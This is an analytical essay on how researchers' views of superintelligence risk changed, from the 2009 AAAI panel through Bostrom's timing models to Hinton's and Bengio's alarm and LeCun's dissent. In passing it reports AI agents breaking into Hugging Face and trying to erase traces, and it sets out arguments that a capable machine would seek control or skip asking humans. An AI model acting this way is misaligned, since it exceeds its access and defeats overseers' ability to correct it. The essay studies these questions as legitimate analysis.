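The panel's members generally doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also thought it worth researching further how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

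The interim report states this comfort without arguing for it. It does not specify which step of Good's reasoning the panel rejected, or whether anybody considered a machine that does harm by following its instructions. It is also odd that the group proposed to reassure the public about an event that some of its members thought nobody had properly defined. Still, the second group's list has held up well, and research on verifying what a system will do is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted from the profession.

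A 2012 book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. A commentary printed with it took a view much like Vinge's. The writer thought that better tools for collaboration were the most important way to get a good outcome, and that the work didn't need lone advocates because more and more people would join it anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

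### From no urgency to the Asilomar principles

In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings were alarmist and came from outside the field. Five years later, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers thought differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

Over those five years, researchers watched neural networks do something the field had failed to do for decades, and they revised their opinion of what might come next. Nobody had refuted the panel's view or produced a decisive new argument. The revision was reasonable if their calm had depended on slow progress, as the interim report suggests. It also means that the profession had judged the danger by how far off it seemed, although Yudkowsky's question about goals would have been the same however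 far off the danger was.

The change showed in institutions as well. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new Stanford University project back to the 2008 panel and planned to repeat such a review at intervals for a century. By then, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Yudkowsky's work. According to the entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the textbook reports his advice that designers should build friendliness in from the start, admit that their designs may be flawed, and expect the machine to go on learning.

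In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would grow. They called for research on making it beneficial as well as more capable, and cited the AAAI panel as a similar earlier effort. They included Horvitz, Selman, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg and Russell, as well as two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

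People who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign the letter because it proposed no limits on anyone's work and gave no estimate of the danger. Signing it is therefore poor evidence that someone was alarmed, and Hinton and Bengio did not say they were alarmed until eight years later. But the signatures do show that by 2015 respected researchers could discuss how to control advanced AI without embarrassment.

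The institute held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Kurzweil and Bostrom both spoke in a discussion of superintelligence there. The participants voted on a list of proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least nine in ten of them supported. The signatories included Russell, Bengio and Bostrom. Three of the principles deal directly with matters on which the 2009 panel had been sceptical:

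- Because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI.
- Developers should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.
- Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in their quality or number need strict safety and control measures.

The last of these principles describes Good's intelligence explosion and treats it as something to regulate, whereas eight years earlier the panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely it was. The principles do not predict an explosion. Nobody enforces them, so a company could agree to "strict" measures and decide for itself what "strict" means.

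### Halting, or arriving and then waiting

Yudkowsky soon wanted much more than principles. In March 2023 he declined to sign the letter proposing a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil had refused too, but Yudkowsky objected that the proposal didn't go far enough. In an essay in *Time*, he called for what You On AI Field Guide's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes as "a complete and indefinite halt".

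He repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. They want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities that support it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they set no end date for the ban but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after people have used genetic engineering to produce a team of geniuses who could do it safely. Yudkowsky was already interested in this route in December 2002, when he wrote that he would like to see organisations working on human enhancement, though he thought nobody would pay for it.

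Yudkowsky has changed his mind twice. By 2002 he no longer believed that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself, and by 2023 he no longer expected anyone to solve the problem in time. He has held throughout that superintelligence is possible, would change everything and could be wonderful if people got it right. He now answers Legg's old objection by proposing to slow everyone else down, which would require the kind of inspection and enforcement that Joy called for without saying how to get it.

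Bostrom has moved the other way, at least in emphasis. *Superintelligence* ended by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority" from an impersonal and secular perspective. *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give people's lives meaning if everything went well and machines did all the work. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, he said superintelligence would undermine much of what people now see as the point of their existence.

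His 2026 paper is a direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. If nobody builds superintelligence, he writes, everyone dies anyway, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. His simplest model asks when launching a superintelligence at once would lengthen the average life of people now living:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
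2. With it, medicine could hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
3. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

A second model allows for waiting while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to wait, in years, is:

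t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year. The formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. The formula also implies that the acceptable risk at launch does not depend on the starting risk. With safety improving at that rate, anyone who starts above 19 per cent should wait until the risk falls to that level, and anyone who starts below it should launch at once.

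In the fuller versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress fastest just after there is an AGI to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that an earlier or clumsier pause might push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

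In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper as arguing that superintelligence is worth pursuing even at a non-zero risk to the species. This understates the argument, since a risk as high as 97 per cent is acceptable in the paper's first model. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

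The numbers are large because Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He left the interests of future generations for a later paper that, as he wrote in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, "might never get done". In another 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he had counted future people and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. He also noted there that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people. The two results are consistent, and he has not said that he now thinks the danger is smaller.

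Even among people now alive, an average can hide large losses. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Then a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would still pass his first test, because the three survivors' 1,400 years each would average 42 years across all 100. He did not offer the 97 per cent as an acceptable risk, and his later models make the decision-maker more cautious. But they still add up gains and losses across everyone, whereas a surgeon operates on one patient, who has consented.

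## Researchers who became alarmed later: Russell, Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio

In 2009 the AAAI panel could treat warnings about superintelligence as coming from outside the field, but this became harder when some of the field's best-known researchers began giving the same warnings. Stuart Russell began in 2014. Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio followed within a few months of one another in 2023, after chatbots turned out far better than they had expected. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his opinion after seeing the same chatbots.

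### Russell's question from 1995

Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, changed his mind the least. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Near the end they asked, "What if we do succeed?" They had adapted the question from a novel by David Lodge, in which a panel of literary theorists has no answer when asked what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig thought AI researchers were often in the same position.

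For nearly twenty years Russell rarely raised the question outside the textbook. In spring 2014 he joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in a newspaper article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts a story he was by then telling colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell accepted that AI still needed breakthroughs, but said that "those can happen overnight".

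The story is a good answer to anyone who is sure that a breakthrough is far away, but it gives no reason to expect one soon, because Russell picked a case in which the breakthrough came, and many other breakthroughs never have. He could also be too quick to call a problem solved. He told the magazine that robot locomotion was "done" after watching a video of a four-legged robot that kept its balance when kicked. Ten years later, Rodney Brooks was still predicting that walking humanoids would be unsafe near people.

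Russell's main contribution was a proposal for building safer machines, which he explained in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and Wiener had shown how that goes wrong when the objective is slightly different from what people want. Russell proposed that the machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. It has three choices:

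- If it carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks the owner, who will switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is best because the owner knows something the machine does not. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off.

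The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, and if e is above 0.4 the machine does better by going ahead without asking. A superintelligent machine might well conclude that people's judgment is that bad. It also loses its reason to ask as it becomes sure of what people want, even though it might be mistaken. Russell's proposal is therefore most reassuring for machines that are not much more intelligent than their owners. Companies that make chatbots use a partly similar method, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. But the finished model does not have to keep track of how uncertain it is about what people want.

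Russell later supported stopping some research as well as redesigning it. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

### Hofstadter on chess, translation and the mind

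Hofstadter, who teaches at Indiana University, became famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In it he predicted that no program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might respond to an invitation to play by saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. *Douglas Hofstadter*, an entry in an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the prediction among the things the blog's author has cited him for.

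One reason for his view was the slow progress of chess programs. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would be world champion within ten years, but by the mid-1970s the best programs were only good amateurs. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had also written that experts choose moves mostly by recognising patterns at a glance, while programs searched through huge numbers of possible moves. Hofstadter thought this kind of recognition was central to intelligence, so a program would need it to reach the top. Deep Blue became the strongest player in 1997 by searching faster. By then Hofstadter had already decided, as chess programs improved, that chess required less thought than he had supposed.

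This saved his theory of the mind but made it harder to test, since he could say the same of any skill a machine learned. But he was uneasy well before 2023. In 2000 he organised the Stanford symposium at which Joy defended relinquishment. In a 2019 book, his former student Melanie Mitchell recalled that he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that creativity might turn out to be a bag of tricks, and that a simple program might write music as moving as Chopin's.

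Hofstadter went on criticising the machines in public. In a January 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, he tested Google Translate on an English passage about a couple who have his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the distinction between his and hers. A human translator who understood the passage would have found another way to mark who owned what. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. As late as June 2022, he published absurd questions that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had answered seriously, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

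A year later he said in a podcast interview that it was "a very traumatic experience" to have some of his deepest convictions give way. The speed of progress had surprised him. He compared his terror to watching a tsunami approach, and thought that AI would soon eclipse people. He was less sure that people would die, though he said it was conceivable. Even if they survived, he said, they might become almost insignificant beside something far more intelligent.

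Hofstadter also now thought that the human mind was less mysterious and less impenetrably complex than he had imagined when writing his book. The success of chatbots does not show this, because a machine may get the same results in a simpler way, as Deep Blue had. It does refute his belief that a machine would need something like a human mind before it could use language well. He had been confident that such machines were far off largely because of that belief. He remained critical of chatbots' writing, and that July, again in *The Atlantic*, he complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

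### Hinton before 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked on neural networks for decades when most of the field thought they were a dead end. He is known especially for his work on backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In 2015 a *New Yorker* reporter overheard him talking to Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people.

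Bostrom asked Hinton why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Robert Oppenheimer had used similar language about the atomic bomb.

When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because her biology makes her respond to it, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He was therefore already pessimistic about control in 2015, eight years before he became widely known for this view, but he had no reason then to think the problem would arise in his lifetime.

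### Why copies that share what they learn alarmed him

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He gave his age, 75, as one reason. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, the other was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long believed that computer models were weaker than brains. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his opinion and now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people.

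Language models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture at MIT, explained how this might be possible:

1. A digital computer uses a lot of energy and needs precise manufacturing. In return, exactly the same model can run on different machines, so it survives when one of them breaks.
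2. A brain, or a low-power analogue computer that imitated one, makes use of the quirks of its own hardware. What it has learned is tied to that hardware and dies with it.
3. A brain can pass on its knowledge only by getting another brain to imitate what it says and does. Hinton called education "a slow and painful process".
4. Thousands of identical digital copies can each study different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections.
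5. Backpropagation, which digital computers can run, also works better at large scale than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

Sharing works because the copies are identical. If n copies start with the same strength w for a given connection, and their separate studies suggest changes of Δ₁ to Δₙ, they all adopt the new value:

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Two people cannot do this, because no connection in one brain does exactly the same job as a connection in the other. In a BBC interview reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

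The argument is a good explanation of why one model can know so much about so many subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model will be more intelligent, since a well-read person may reason badly. Before it can use language, a model is also trained on far more text than any child hears, so people still seem to learn more from each example. The method of sharing was not new in 2023, since Google's engineers had been training large networks on many machines at once for a decade. Hinton already knew most of this argument when he expected AI no sooner than 2070, and the new evidence was how well the resulting models performed.

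He combined this with an argument much like Steve Omohundro's, that a machine able to set its own subgoals will seek control because control helps with almost any goal. He did not think machines would be vicious, and in the lecture abstract he expected them to be less prone to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and did not evolve. But he thought it unlikely that anyone could stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control.

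At first Hinton had no remedy. In May 2023 he said that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing. The heading of *Geoffrey Hinton*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, quotes his phrase "far too late". He had told *The New York Times* that he regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He had been more candid in 2015 about why he did the research.

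### Hinton in 2026

In December 2024, the year he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. By November 2026 he expected machines more intelligent than people in three to ten years, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports from an American television interview. He also endorsed other researchers' estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity in the next decade, a similar risk to his 2024 estimate but over ten years instead of thirty.

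His advice to politicians became more urgent too. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced that Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra would speak to senators of both parties behind closed doors on 16 September. Asked at a closed briefing at the Capitol how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News. The year is a deadline for making rules, not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. Hinton said researchers used to put its arrival 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many now said only a few.

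Hinton told reporters afterwards that "AI is designing better AI", which is I. J. Good's feedback loop, and that "We need to slow down." He was more cautious about the loop in November. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, which summarises a Channel 4 News interview, he described machines that build their successors without human help as a stage humanity is approaching. The November claim is easier to defend, since an AI that helps engineers design its successor is still a long way from replacing them.

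He was also inconsistent about the incident that had frightened many people that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and tried to erase the traces. In September he called it a "little Chernobyl", but by November he was comparing it to Three Mile Island, the much less harmful American reactor accident of 1979, and warning that a Chernobyl was still to come. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, relaying an interview with *The Guardian*, reports that he gave a temporary failure of the financial or energy system as an example and expects something of the kind this year or next.

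Some of Hinton's latest alarm comes from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. Christiano was the main speaker at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, an event that Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called a "three-year alarm bell". He said that if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, the chance of AI taking control would be something like a coin toss. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because the coin toss assumes that nobody intervenes. Hinton, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), said that Christiano thought a loss of control could happen within 18 months. Hinton said he found this terrifying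 and would pass it on to government leaders that Friday.

That Friday, 13 November, he spoke to the European Union's heads of government in Dublin. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) reports that he recalled his own ten-year estimate there and called Christiano's much shorter one worrying. He was reasonable to take seriously a specialist who had studied the problem for longer, but his concern doesn't make Christiano's 18 months the estimate of two experts.

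Hinton now wants developers to prove to an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He also rejects the argument that the West must keep developing AI so that China does not win, though in 2023 he cited rivalry with China as a reason nobody could stop.

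In August 2025 Hinton returned to his 2015 example of a mother and baby and suggested, as a hopeful technical approach, that engineers give machines something like maternal instincts. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Evolution gave mothers those instincts over millions of years, and nobody knows how to give them to a machine, so he has restated the alignment problem without solving it. Even so, he told *The Guardian* that he was not a doomer and that AI could lead to a wonderful future, though people might have been better off if they had never developed it.

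### Bengio's account of his own resistance

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal gave the fullest account of how he changed his mind. In early 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that he worried more about people misusing AI than about computers taking over. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he tried to explain why he had taken so long to change his mind.

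He had thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and his other reasons for not worrying depended on that. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it yet. He also expected society to get large benefits long before any danger arose.

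Bengio read Russell's book before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that a machine's behaviour might differ from what people intended, but he did not take in what it meant for his own work. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He now thinks this was partly self-protection, because researchers want to believe their careers have done some good.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He had spent years trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, and his papers had argued that current methods lacked some ingredient for it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning, although he thought it likely that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing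 and data. He reasoned that if more computing and data had improved reasoning this much, and his own research might supply part of what was still missing, human-level AI could be close. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

TIME describes Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. During those months he signed the letter asking for a pause and began reading more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also took up Hinton's argument about copies, noting that people can pass on about 39 bits a second by talking, while computers can exchange far more. At the speed of speech, it would take 13 years to read out the changes to a billion connections at 16 bits each.

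Bengio first changed his estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, and then became worried about its dangers when he read arguments that had been available for years. Bengio (2023) wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That doesn't make him right, but it makes it less likely that he was looking for reasons to be afraid. According to the podcast Obsolete, he and Hinton were the lead signatories of a short statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

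### What Bengio did next

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI. This system would have no goals of its own. It would be designed to explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could also supervise AI agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

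The idea is attractive because a machine without goals has no reason to seek control. In 2015 Bostrom had considered something similar, an oracle that answers only yes or no, but doubted that it would be much safer because "There might be agent-like processes within it." Another difficulty is that customers want machines that do things, so companies sell agents. LawZero's system could make these agents safer, but only if the companies that build them install it and accept its refusals.

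Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence for governments without recommending policies, and describes experts as divided on the chance of losing control of AI. Bengio himself takes a stronger view, and told Wiblin in an interview that "Even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. In Bostrom's simplest model, almost any risk below 97 per cent would be acceptable. Taken literally, Bengio's standard would rule out nearly every policy, including a pause, which has its own dangers. He used it to argue for trying several technical approaches to safety at once, a conclusion that is much easier to accept.

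### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist at New York University, pioneered neural networks that recognise images, and led AI research at Meta until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He does not doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he thinks that large language models will not get there, however large they become, and that the fear of a takeover is misplaced.

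One of his arguments is arithmetical. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 per cent. This calculation rests on the weak assumption that the model cannot recover from an error. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance for 1,000 tokens rises to 90 per cent. Newer models do correct themselves while they work on a problem. LeCun is still right that errors accumulate over a long task, but the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of the task.

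Another of his arguments concerns data. In 2024 he compared a four-year-old child with a large language model:

1. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, have brought in about 10¹⁵ bytes.
3. The model has read about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
4. The child has therefore received some 50 times as much data as the model, and all of it through the eyes.

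LeCun infers that text holds too little information about the physical world. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up to reason and talk as well as anyone. They may learn what they need from touch and movement, which would support part of LeCun's argument but not his figure.

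LeCun's predictions about particular abilities have done badly. In a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots could say what would happen to the object. He had predicted that text would not contain this pattern, so he was wrong even if, as he can reply, the chatbots had only picked up patterns in text.

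LeCun has a stronger case on physical skill. Household robots still cannot do what a child does without thinking, and Brooks, who shares LeCun's doubts, has decades of experience of how hard that is. If human-level intelligence has to include physical skills, language models alone may well never reach it. But training now rewards the systems that laboratories sell for solving problems as well as predicting the next word, and many can search the web and run programs. LeCun could be right about pure language models even if systems developed from them reached human level.

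LeCun's alternative is a system that learns from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, in outline rather than in every detail, and uses those predictions to plan. His new company is trying to build it, so he has a commercial interest in the rival approach failing, as Brooks has in humanoid robots failing. If LeCun succeeds, he will have built the kind of machine Bengio fears, one that understands the physical world and plans its own actions. LeCun would give it goals with guardrails built into them, while Bengio wants a machine with no goals.

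LeCun's doubts about language models do little to support his calm about danger. In 2024 he put human-level AI at least a decade away and probably much more, but a decade falls within Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years. His calm relies on a separate claim, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 article, that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and does not come with intelligence. Hinton's argument about subgoals addresses that claim directly, since a machine with no wish to dominate could still seek control if this helps it achieve its other goals.

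### Whether dates or danger moved them

| Researcher | Earlier expectation | Later expectation | What he had said or known about danger before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | No date, but breakthroughs "can happen overnight" (2015) | No fixed date | Asked in 1995 what would follow from success |
| Hofstadter | Far off | People "soon" eclipsed (2023) | Organised a public debate on it in 2000 |
| Hinton | "No sooner than 2070" (2015) | 3 to 10 years (2026) | Doubted in 2015 that people could control it |
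| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Had read Russell's argument by 2019 |

Hinton, Hofstadter and Bengio became alarmed because they came to expect superintelligence sooner. All three had known for years of the idea that machines might escape human control, and none of them reported a new argument that had made control look harder. Bengio did come to think the danger was greater, but only after his shorter timeline led him to read about it. Russell, by contrast, began to campaign without claiming that superintelligence was near.

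Predicted dates for superintelligence should affect how urgently people prepare, but they have much less bearing on whether it would be dangerous. The three men's change of mind adds little evidence on that question. LeCun's position supports this reading. He accepts that machines will surpass people, perhaps within a few decades, but is calm because he thinks people will be able to control them.

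The changes of mind were not independent either. Bengio cites Russell's book and a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, and all of them were reacting to the same few chatbots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent conclusions would be. Hinton and Bengio know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but Hinton's record shows that this does not make forecasting easy. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train radiologists. Expertise in neural networks is also less useful for predicting how a superintelligent machine would behave. Bengio admitted in his 2023 essay that nobody has any experience with machines more capable than people, so there are no statistics on what is safe.

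## How fast: the dated forecasts against the record

Forecasts of when somebody will build a superhuman machine are easier to check than forecasts of how it would behave, because some of the dates people have predicted over the past sixty years have passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
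| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer with the brain's power, at 100 trillion instructions a second | About 2030 | Close or already here, depending on what one counts |
| Moravec, 2008 | A robot with a lizard's mind that does simple chores | 2010 | Missed |
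| Moravec, 2008 | A robot with a person's intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A $1,000 computer with the brain's power, at 20,000 trillion calculations a second | 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines that routinely pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Brooks, 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, if language models count as beyond deep learning |
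| Brooks, 2018 | A conversational program with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Wrong, by his own account |
| Brooks, 2018 | A laboratory robot that can find its way around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | None by July 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | An AI system at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |

Every forecast of human-level machine intelligence whose date has passed was wrong. This is weaker evidence for Brooks than it seems, because the forecasts with the earliest dates are tested first. A prediction for 1985 could be checked long before one for 2029, and a prediction of "centuries" cannot be confirmed for centuries. Good's error was also milder than Simon's, because Good claimed only better than even odds.

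### Grading Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if what it described was only a few years away, which he thought close enough because the book made predictions for whole decades. He was replying to critics who, he said, picked out his few failures. One of them had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones.

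In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". According to his companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help and 9 did, each taking the statements in a different random order. Of their marks, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false". A second group, which Malo Bourgon organised separately on a volunteering site, was harsher, with 30 per cent of marks on the true side and 57 per cent on the false side.

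Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap between his score and theirs. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, he would still have 78 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how he interprets the rest. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers in their clothing and jewellery, and he marked this true because they carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also marked true his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, citing image sensors, while admitting that such chips were not yet common everywhere. Someone who remembers 2009 might well call both predictions false. Each of his interpretations is defensible by itself, but in the disputed cases he discusses, he keeps choosing the one that raises his score.

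The number of predictions also depends on who divides up the text. Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 in the same book and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reported that count and called the scoring "a difficult and contentious exercise". Armstrong divided the text more finely, which sometimes helped Kurzweil. For example, Armstrong counted a sentence about intelligent motorways separately from the next one, which said local roads would stay conventional, so Kurzweil could earn a point for the second alone. His score may also have suffered because the volunteers did not know about some products that already existed, as one reader suggested, but nobody checked this.

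In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 marks on 105 statements. About 24 per cent of the marks were on the true side, and half were plain "false". The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality or touch at a distance, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes. They gave one of their best marks to a prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did, which was far from obvious in 1999.

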